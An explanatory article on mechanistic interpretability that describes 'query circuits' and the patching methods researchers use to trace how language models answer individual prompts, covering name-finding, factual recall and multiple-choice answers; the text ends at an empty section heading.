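# Query circuits: explaining how a language model answers a single prompt

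## What a query circuit is and what it has to explain

A query circuit is a small part of a language model's internal wiring that researchers propose as the explanation of why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with reverse-engineering neural networks. Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number in it, but training produces those numbers without explaining what they do. Most circuit research has studied general skills, such as how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence, while query circuit research applies the same tools to a single prompt and reply.

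*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) illustrates the aim with a medical exam question. A 35-year-old man with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, has new pain in his legs that gets worse when he puts weight on them. The possible causes are (A) avascular necrosis of the femoral head, in which bone at the top of the thigh dies for lack of blood, (B) a slipped disc, (C) narrowing of the hip joint and (D) osteoporosis. The model answers A with a probability of 0.81.

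An explanation of this answer has to show how the model arrived at A. A doctor would choose A because doctors often treat sarcoidosis with steroids, which can cause this kind of bone damage. The model may have followed a similar chain, used a looser association between weight-bearing and hips, or simply leaned towards the first option (models do have position biases of this sort). All of these produce the same letter, so we can't distinguish them from the letter alone, but we might be able to by examining the computation between the prompt and the letter.

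### The model as a graph

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Wu and Barez end their multiple-choice prompts with an opening bracket after "Answer:", so that the whole answer is a single token, the option letter.

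Nearly all current language models are transformers, and circuit research describes them in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits.

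Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the head adds a weighted mixture of the values to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies from there. In the sarcoidosis prompt, a head at the final bracket might copy information from the name of the disease or from the text of option A.

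The other kind is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each layer has one, and it transforms the vector at each token position without using the vectors at other positions. If the model links sarcoidosis to steroids, an MLP block is one place where this could happen, because it can add information about steroids to the stream even if the word "steroids" isn't in the prompt.

Because each component's input is a sum, a researcher can change one term of the sum for one component while every other component still receives the original term. This makes it reasonable to draw the model as a graph. A node is a head or an MLP block, and an edge is the route by which one node's output feeds a later node's input. The graph has many edges because, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, every node in a modern transformer has an edge to every node downstream of it.

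GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the usual test model in circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. A head in the first layer can receive only the embedding, and each later layer can also receive the 13 nodes of every layer before it. A head in layer *n*, counting from zero, therefore has 1 + 13*n* sources. Each source counts three times, because an earlier node can affect a head's query, key or value independently. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 36 × (1 + 13*n*) edges per layer, or 31,320 over all 12 layers. An MLP block has only one input, but it also receives the 12 heads of its own layer, so it has 13 + 13*n* sources, or 1,014 over the whole model. The output receives the embedding and all 156 nodes, which adds 157 edges.

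Wu and Barez ran most of their experiments on a newer and larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from Meta. The same arithmetic applies:

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 16 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Edges into heads | 31,320 | 381,696 |
| Edges into MLP blocks | 1,014 | 4,488 |
| Edges into the output | 157 | 529 |
| All edges | 32,491 | 386,713 |

(There is a wrinkle in the Llama column. The model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, which the heads share. The total of 386,713 comes out only if each head counts as having its own.)

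More than 96% of the edges in either model lead into attention heads, but this doesn't mean attention matters more. The graph splits attention into individual heads and treats each MLP block as a single node, even though an MLP block in the Llama model contains 8,192 hidden units. The number of edges also doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, because each edge covers all token positions at once. A list of edges therefore shows which components are involved, but not which words they were processing.

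A circuit is a subset of these edges, proposed as the part responsible for some behaviour. In the sarcoidosis illustration, the query circuit alone still gives A, now with a probability of 0.56. The meaning of "alone" here depends on how researchers switch off parts of a model.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

Every edge carries some signal on any prompt, so watching the model run doesn't reveal which edges the answer depends on. To find out, researchers have to intervene. The bluntest way is ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average, or a value from another prompt.

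The choice of replacement matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on receiving a typical nonzero value. So they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head was carrying while preserving the information that it was carrying a name.

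Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run, to see what changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the prediction, which should be Rome.
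3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the third run yields Paris, that component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the procedure for each component shows which ones carry such information.

One can also patch the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, and see which replacement breaks the answer "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions can give different results. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, while breaking A alone ruins the result. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and breaking just one does no visible harm. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take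 over copying the name only once the regular heads are disabled. A researcher who breaks one part at a time can therefore underestimate how much a part matters.

Researchers usually study circuits by disrupting parts of the model and seeing how its answer changes. Wu and Barez define an edge's importance by what happens to the answer when that edge carries its value from a second prompt while the rest of the model processes the first. Hanna and colleagues test a whole circuit by doing this to every edge outside it. Each edge inside the circuit passes on what its source node is currently producing, while each edge outside passes on what its source node produced on the second prompt. A circuit with every edge therefore gives the model's ordinary answer to the first prompt, and a circuit with no edges gives its answer to the second.

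### The corrupted prompt

That second prompt, called the corrupted prompt, is a version of the original with the decisive clue removed or changed. The choice of corrupted prompt matters because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The swap doesn't change what the prompts have in common, so patching misses components that respond only to that.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how much turns on this, using an IOI sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John then gives something away. Here are some of their variants:

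| Names in the sentence, in order | What differs from the original | What patching can then locate |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John | Nothing (this is the original) | |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | The names, in the same pattern | Where the model represents which names they are |
| John, Mary, Mary | Who gives and who receives | The identity and position of the recipient |
| Mary, John, Mary | John and Mary trade places throughout | The recipient's identity, but not the position |
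| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | Whatever responds to the repetition |

For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the four options unchanged. In the medical example, this deletes the patient, the disease and the pain. The edges that connect the case to the options should then stand out, while edges that only help the model reply with a letter should drop out because they do the same job in both runs. Wu and Barez contrast this with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, an earlier shared test for such methods, which relabels the options from letters to numbers. A circuit from that contrast consists mostly of edges that match up labels. Both circuits are valid for the same question and answer, but the first shows how the model connects the case to the options, and the second mostly shows how it matches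 labels.

Corrupting a prompt can go subtly wrong. In one well-known task, the model must complete a sentence about a war that began in, for example, 1741 with a later year, and the standard corrupted prompt changes the start to 1701. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found that all the heads important for the original prompt are also important for this version, which makes sense, since a war that began in 1701 must also end after it began. When they used 1700 instead, the heads that compare the years became less important. Zhang and Nanda found that the method of corruption also matters. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's key words, while others swap in different words. On factual questions put to GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, noise made the MLP blocks in one range of layers look two to five times as important as a swap did.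 Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words because noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes.

### Scoring the answer

All these experiments need a measure of how far the answer has moved. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one or ones. In the IOI sentence, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

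Heimersheim and Nanda give a good reason to use the logit difference instead of the probability of the right answer. Components add to the residual stream, and these additions translate roughly into additions to the logits, so a component that adds 2 to the difference does so whatever the other components add. The same contribution can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that predicts only that some name comes next. A single logit also has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers who study individual logits therefore have to choose a baseline. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) subtracts the average over the vocabulary.

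The measure increases when the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's logit falls, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like an improvement if the model was confident in the wrong answer before the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

With four options, Wu and Barez subtract the average score of the three incorrect options from the score of the correct one. If only necrosis and a narrowed joint were likely answers for the model, including the other two options in the average dilutes the comparison that mattered. The measure also keeps the correct option as its reference point when the model picks a wrong one, which makes it an indirect way to trace an error.

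### A skill or a single answer

A capability circuit is a circuit found by averaging over many prompts that call for the same skill. A standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of Wang and colleagues, a set of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads that are mainly responsible for finding the right name in IOI sentences. Such a circuit explains how the model does a kind of task, but it explains the model's answer to a particular sentence only if the model treats all such sentences alike, which some researchers doubt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises the averaging step for assuming a single mechanism without testing for one. Franco, Tassis and colleagues argue in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) that circuits differ from prompt to prompt even within one task.

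A query circuit is a circuit found inside the original model to explain its answer to one prompt. The term comes from Tung-Yu Wu of the University of Oxford and Fazl Barez of Oxford and the company Martian. Their motivation is partly practical. A circuit for indirect objects does little to explain why a medical system recommended surgery for a certain patient, and most questions people ask a model don't belong to a family of near-identical prompts that one could average over.

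Wu and Barez also criticize existing ways to explain single prompts, many of which rely on a replacement model, a second network trained to imitate parts of the original using more readable features. Training one takes a lot of compute, and where it imitates poorly, the explanation may describe the replacement rather than the original model. Wu and Barez look for circuits in the original network instead, and report that small ones exist even for exam questions, with 1.3% of the edges reproducing about 60% of the model's behaviour on average.

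Ferrando and Voita traced individual predictions inside the original model two years before Wu and Barez, and without any corrupted prompt. Their method starts from the final vector and works backwards. Since each vector in the stream is a sum, the method keeps the terms closest to the total, moves on to the nodes those terms came from, and repeats. This takes one run of the model and works for any prediction. But closeness to the sum only describes that run. The model might give the same answer without a large term, and checking this requires an intervention. Wu and Barez add an attempt to find, for an arbitrary question, a set of edges that still produces the answer when everything else carries the wrong information.

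### What an account of one answer has to deliver

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat an explanation as the answer to a "why" question and distinguish two ways it can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the steps inside the model. The sarcoidosis circuit still gives A, so it is behaviourally faithful to a degree. That is some evidence that its steps match the model's, but a subset of edges might reach the right letter by a route that the full model doesn't rely on. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they add that a mechanistic explanation should trace a continuous causal chain and yield predictions that could turn out false.

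For a single answer, these demands come down to five things that one would want to be told:

- Which tokens mattered. Did the name of the disease count, or only the pain on weight-bearing? The graph of heads and MLP blocks doesn't settle this, because its edges ignore token positions.
- Which heads moved what. A circuit lists heads and the routes between them. What passed along a route (the disease, a symptom, the letter A) takes further work to establish.
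- What the MLP blocks added. If the answer depended on a fact that is nowhere in the prompt, the account should say where it entered the stream.
- Why this answer beat the alternatives. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Against "crying", the word that favours "barking" is "dog". Against "walking", it is "stop". So the list of tokens that mattered can change with the rival one has in mind, and "why A and not C?" may have a different answer from "why A and not D?"
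- What would happen if a part were changed. If the account holds that a certain head carried the disease to the final position, then giving that head its output from a prompt about another disease should shift the answer, and the account should say in which direction before anyone runs the experiment.

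## How attention heads and MLP blocks turn a question into an answer

Researchers have most closely studied how models produce answers to three kinds of question: those whose answer is a name in the prompt, those that require a fact learned in training, and those that come with a document to read. Attention heads and MLP blocks play different roles in each case.

### Finding a name in the prompt

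The classic example is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit's 26 attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, steer attention away from that name, and copy the remaining one, "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the IOI task to study GPT-2 Small.

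| Heads | Number | Where they act | What they mostly attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Send much the same signal by a shorter route |
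| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching. This technique changes a head's output only along the direct routes to a chosen receiver and keeps all other heads at their original outputs, whereas ordinary activation patching changes the head's output for everything downstream. The replacement values again came from sentences with three unrelated names.

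When the researchers patched the path from each head to the logits, three heads stood out because this sharply lowered the logit difference. These are the name movers, which give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that they copy names, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

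Next they looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". By patching the routes into the name movers' queries, they found the S-inhibition heads. Replacing the signal from those heads moved the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". The signal contains both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and the position matters more. Reversing only the name information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing only the position information lowered it to −0.99, which means the model favoured "John".

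When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because backup heads compensated. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, but others attend equally to both names or mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, produced this redundancy, but they didn't test this. Backup heads make a single answer harder to explain, because they contribute little to it but would have produced nearly the same answer if the name movers had failed.

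The circuit alone reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit has left nothing out, both should change by the same amount. The circuit passed this test for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for sets that would make it fail found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference.

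The account did make a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts in which the wrong name won from 0.7% to 23%, whereas an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. (Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.)

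Even a complete version of this circuit would explain only part of the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) points out that the model has to predict that a name comes next as well as which name it is. The logit difference doesn't measure the first part, which isn't trivial, since GPT-2 Small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%.

The circuit also contains no MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues left them all running and studied only the heads. In a side experiment, removing the first MLP block reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other single block had little effect, but removing all the others together brought the logit difference to −1.1. So the later blocks do something the task requires that the circuit doesn't explain.

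### Recalling a fact

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" doesn't contain the answer, "Apple", so no attention head can copy it. Researchers describe such prompts in terms of a subject (Beats Music), a relation (owned by) and an attribute that the model has to supply (Apple).

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that matter most for recalling the attribute. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Then they restored the original values of different parts of the model. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, with the strongest effects in the middle layers. Restoring attention outputs at that token recovered only 1.6 points. They proposed that the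 middle-layer MLP blocks take in a subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later carries this to the end of the prompt.

Noise can exaggerate the role of MLP blocks, as Zhang and Nanda found in this same model, but Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, reached a similar view without using it. They studied about 1,200 prompts in GPT-2 XL and as many in the larger GPT-J, all of which the models answered correctly, and described three steps:

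1. Early MLP blocks enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many associated facts. When Geva and colleagues converted the vector at "Iron Man" into scores for words, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Across subjects, the share of top tokens that also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject approached 50%. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero at this position cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.
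2. The relation reaches the last position. Preventing the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, over a window of layers, lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
3. Heads in later layers extract the attribute. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs.

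In the Beats Music prompt, the subject comes before the relation and a token can't attend to later tokens, so the MLP blocks enrich "Beats Music" before the model has processed "is owned by". They therefore have to supply many facts about the subject, and the heads have to select one. The heads can't just pick the top-ranked attribute, because the right one ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector at the point of extraction. The heads also seem to store some facts themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some head already linked the subject to the attribute.

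Chughtai and colleagues found that this last step is less tidy than it sounds. Working mainly with Pythia-2.8B, an openly available research model, they calculated how much each head adds directly to the logit of each possible answer, and which tokens that contribution comes from. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of contribution add up to "Italy":

- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy".
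- Relation heads read from "country of" and raise the names of many countries.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP blocks at the last position raise many countries, without favouring the right one.

The model chooses "Italy" over other answers because both the subject and the relation support it. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then requiring more than 1.5 points, so that it has to pass both checks.

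Subject heads operate even when their contribution is useless. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises the logit for "basketball". A head can therefore add to the right answer without having responded to the question, which matters when explaining a single answer. Relation heads raise the logits for "Italy" and "Spain" about equally, so they contribute almost nothing to the difference between the two. The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts, and the calculation covers only direct contributions to the logits, so it misses any effect a head has through later components.

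### Does the account of recall hold in other models?

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still presents the same basic account, in which MLP blocks retrieve a fact and a head carries it to the last position. The broadest test is *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which examined 17 models. Early MLP blocks had the largest effects in the GPT models and most of the Llama models. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in attention.

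But their own interventions gave conflicting results on this. Restoring early attention in Qwen-2.5-1.5B greatly helped recover the right answer. Yet when they restored the subject's state while keeping the most influential attention layer corrupted, the recovery shrank by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. (In Llama-3.2-1B, the base version of the model that Wu and Barez use, the figures were 11% and 89%.) Choe and colleagues suspect that information bypasses a single blocked attention layer. When they zeroed five consecutive layers instead, early attention in Qwen again looked important.

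A simpler explanation than storage in attention is that early attention combines the tokens of a name like "Michael Jordan", which must happen before an MLP block can look the name up. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) found this division in Pythia-2.8B, where the first two attention layers combine the parts of an athlete's name and five MLP blocks then look up the sport. Blocking early attention would therefore ruin recall even if attention stored no facts.

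*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds support from models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Restoring the first attention layer gave an effect of 0.238, compared with 0.781 for MLP blocks 1 to 8 and 0.943 for both together. The paper takes this to mean that the MLP lookup depends on what attention writes at the subject. That is plausible, although the MLP blocks alone recovered most of the effect.

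The transformer architecture allows attention heads and MLP blocks to divide the work in different ways. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one transformer in which attention only averages the tokens and an MLP block selects the right attribute. It also constructs one with no MLP block, in which a separate attention head for each relation selects the attribute. Finding out which arrangement a trained model uses therefore requires examining the model.

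Successfully editing a fact in an MLP block is weak evidence that the old fact was stored there, because an edit can work by adding a new association that outweighs the old one. Meng and colleagues changed the weights of a single MLP block so that GPT-2 XL would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris, and the new facts carried over to differently worded prompts. Such experiments once seemed to settle where facts are stored, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that the results of noising and restoring don't predict which MLP layer is best to edit.

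### Answering from a document or from memory

When a prompt includes a document, the model can copy the answer from the text or recall it from training. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate circuit for each. They collected 1,000 factual questions, had a language model write a short passage for each, and then altered the passages. To study copying, they replaced the true answer with a similar one, for example by placing the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle. To study recall, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a hyphen.

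They then ran each model on the altered passage and on a corrupted prompt about something unrelated, such as Big Sur in California. Using path patching, they replaced the output of one component at a time in the altered-passage run with its output from the corrupted run, and scored the component by how much of the answer's probability this removed. They then added components to the patch in order of score until the answer's probability was close to zero.

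Copying depends on few heads. In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, patching about 10 heads raised the average score above 0.95, where 1 means that the model gives the answer no probability. Recall took more than 30 heads to reach a relatively high score, and the two sets of heads overlapped little. MLP blocks mattered for recall in all three models. For copying, they mattered little in Vicuna and Phi-3, but in Llama-3-8B, patching the last MLP block alone gave a score of 0.9. Basu and colleagues suggest that differences in training might explain this, but the block's role remains unclear.

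Two interventions also switched a model from recalling an answer to copying one from the passage. Strengthening attention to the replacement answer in the copying circuit's main attention layers did so in 92% of the recall cases. Replacing the outputs of the recall circuit's main MLP blocks with averages did so in 68%. This is good evidence that the two circuits differ in function as well as in components.

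The recall circuit covers only part of recall. Basu and colleagues patched only at the last position, and their main results cover only direct effects on the output. The enrichment that Geva and colleagues describe happens earlier, at the subject, so this method would miss it. A passage with a hyphen in place of the answer is also an odd test of memory, because it contains no competing answer for the model to reject.

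Basu and colleagues used the copying circuit to trace answers back to their source. Some of its heads focus sharply on the answer in the passage, and just one of them can show where an answer came from. For each word of the reply, their method finds the part of the passage that this head attends to most. It requires no extra run of the model, and on several question-answering datasets it located the source better than asking the model to cite it, comparing sentences for similarity, or using gradients. They also steered the model by adding the located text to the prompt as a hint, which raised accuracy by up to 9% without changing anything inside the model.

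They observed that this head attends strongly to the replaced word in the passage even when the model answers from memory, which complicates using the head as an explanation. Its attention shows where an answer appears in the passage, but establishing whether the model used that answer requires an intervention.

Other research supports the broad distinction between copying and recall. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared tasks that require stored knowledge with tasks that require understanding a context, and found that all but one of the models it tested relied on different heads for the two. But a head's role can change with the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) identified the heads that most favoured the prompt over memory when a passage contained a substituted answer. When the conflict came from a coherent passage instead,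 half of these heads had the opposite effect. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably. A head labelled a "context head" on one set of prompts therefore still has to be tested on the prompt that a query circuit is meant to explain.

### What happens inside the MLP blocks

In all these accounts, heads at the last position fetch information from earlier in the prompt. Researchers can often also identify what directs those heads, such as a pointer to the repeated name in the IOI circuit or the relation in factual recall. The accounts explain much less about the MLP blocks. They show that removing certain blocks ruins the answer, and sometimes what a vector contains before and after a group of blocks, but not how the blocks change it.

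Nanda and colleagues tried to fill this gap by studying a deliberately simple case, in which Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the lookup to five MLP blocks that still produced the correct sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. But after six to seven person-months, they had no satisfactory account of how those blocks work.

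They could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer. One of their hypotheses was that the first few blocks turn each name into a distinctive code with no information about the sport, and that the later blocks use the code to look up the sport. If so, a simple classifier reading the vectors between the early blocks should name the sport no better than chance. But its accuracy rose gradually from block to block.

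There may not be much more to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to memorise each fact separately, and the steps it uses to look up a fact needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest treating the early MLP blocks as a black box that turns a name into facts, and studying how later components use those facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, also describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear, and instead build MLP blocks to store chosen facts.

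For the sarcoidosis question, a circuit could show that the answer depends on an early MLP block without showing whether the block supplied "steroids" or only a loose association with bone damage.

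## How models answer multiple-choice questions

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an answer and then output its letter. In the sarcoidosis example, the answer is avascular necrosis and the letter is A. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. A circuit for the letter A may explain only this step, because the same attention heads could produce the letter regardless of how the model chose the answer.

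Some models can identify the right answer but fail to give its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The version with 70 billion parameters scored 68% with letters and 65% with text. The researchers also asked the models which of four options matched a given word, which requires no factual knowledge. Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the correct one.

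*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap with prompts like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model tested could reply with the colour, but some couldn't reply with the letter of the matching option. Olmo 7B, an open model with saved training checkpoints, went from near-chance accuracy at giving the letter to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

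### Heads that fetch the letter

Lieberum and colleagues traced how the largest Chinchilla model produces the answer letter, but chose not to study how it recalls the relevant knowledge. They calculated how much each head and MLP block adds directly to the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average of the four letters. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 supplied 80% of the positive contributions. Patching these 45 from one question's run into another's recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question.

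The most informative of the 45 are the correct letter heads. From the final position, they attend to the label of the correct option and raise the logit of that letter. Their queries depend on content gatherers, heads in earlier layers that attend from the final position to the last words of the correct option's text. The main content gatherer, in layer 24, adds little to the logits directly, but patching it has a large effect because the correct letter heads rely on it. Lieberum and colleagues didn't establish what makes a content gatherer attend to the right text, so the model's choice remains unexplained.

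In Chinchilla, the parts of the correct letter heads' queries and keys that distinguish the four labels can be reduced to three dimensions with no loss of performance, and they seemed to encode something like "Nth item in a list". If the heads used only list position, they should work equally well with other labels. But with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads didn't seem to contribute. So the heads respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the familiar letters A to D.

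Even with ordinary labels, Lieberum and colleagues could not explain why patching almost any one of the 45 components from a question whose answer was B made B less favoured.

### Where the letter first appears

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the layer at which three smaller open models select the answer letter. They took pairs of prompts that asked the same question but put the correct option in different places, and patched the vector at the last position from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, the answer switched at layer 24 of 32, and a single attention head caused the switch. Later layers then made the chosen letter more probable. The attention heads favoured one letter over the others, while the MLP blocks raised all four about equally.

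When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers still favoured the letters A to D. The model switched abruptly to the correct label at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the token at that position.

*MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested this distinction directly by patching between prompts that differed in both the labels and the position of the correct option. Suppose the answer is the first option, labelled A, in one prompt and the third option, labelled T, in the other. After a patch from the second prompt into the first, the model should answer with the label of the first prompt's third option if the patch transfers a position, or with T if it transfers a letter.

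One method learns which directions in the vector to patch. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its best patches of position gave the predicted label 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B. Its best patches of the letter did so 94% and 99% of the time, respectively. So both models seem to hold a pointer to the right option that is separate from its letter. The pointer may not always be a position, since *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two other ways models retrieve items they have linked together.

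The experiments on Olmo kept the question and the options the same and changed only the position of the correct option. The judgement that corn is yellow is the same in both runs, so patching can't find it. The choice of corrupted prompt can thus determine which stage a circuit covers.

### Choosing first and binding later

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for the choice itself in vectors earlier in the prompt. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions. They reworded the colour questions to "This object is white. What color is this object?" so the models couldn't answer from memory. Every prompt listed four options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (".

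Wong and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a vector inside the model. One probe used the vector at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. It did poorly in the early layers and well from the middle layers on. They trained it on science questions, but it also picked the right option in all the colour questions, from layer 12 of 28 onward in Llama and layer 20 of 36 onward in Qwen.

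Another probe used the tokens after the last option to predict which of the four options the model had selected. It could do this in the middle layers at the line break just after that option, but only in the late layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

With ordinary labels, the first option is always A, so this doesn't show whether the probe is detecting a letter or a position in the list. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, kept the texts in order, and ran the same probe without retraining it. At the line break after the last option, the probe still identified the position of the winning text but could not identify the correct letter in any layer. Near the point of answering, the pattern reversed. They conclude that the models choose an option just after processing the whole list and bind it to a letter only when they are about to answer.

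The probes' target is sometimes described as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model selects. These are usually the same on easy questions, but when the model gets a question wrong, a probe could identify the correct option without revealing anything about how the model chose its answer.

### Does the model use what the probes read?

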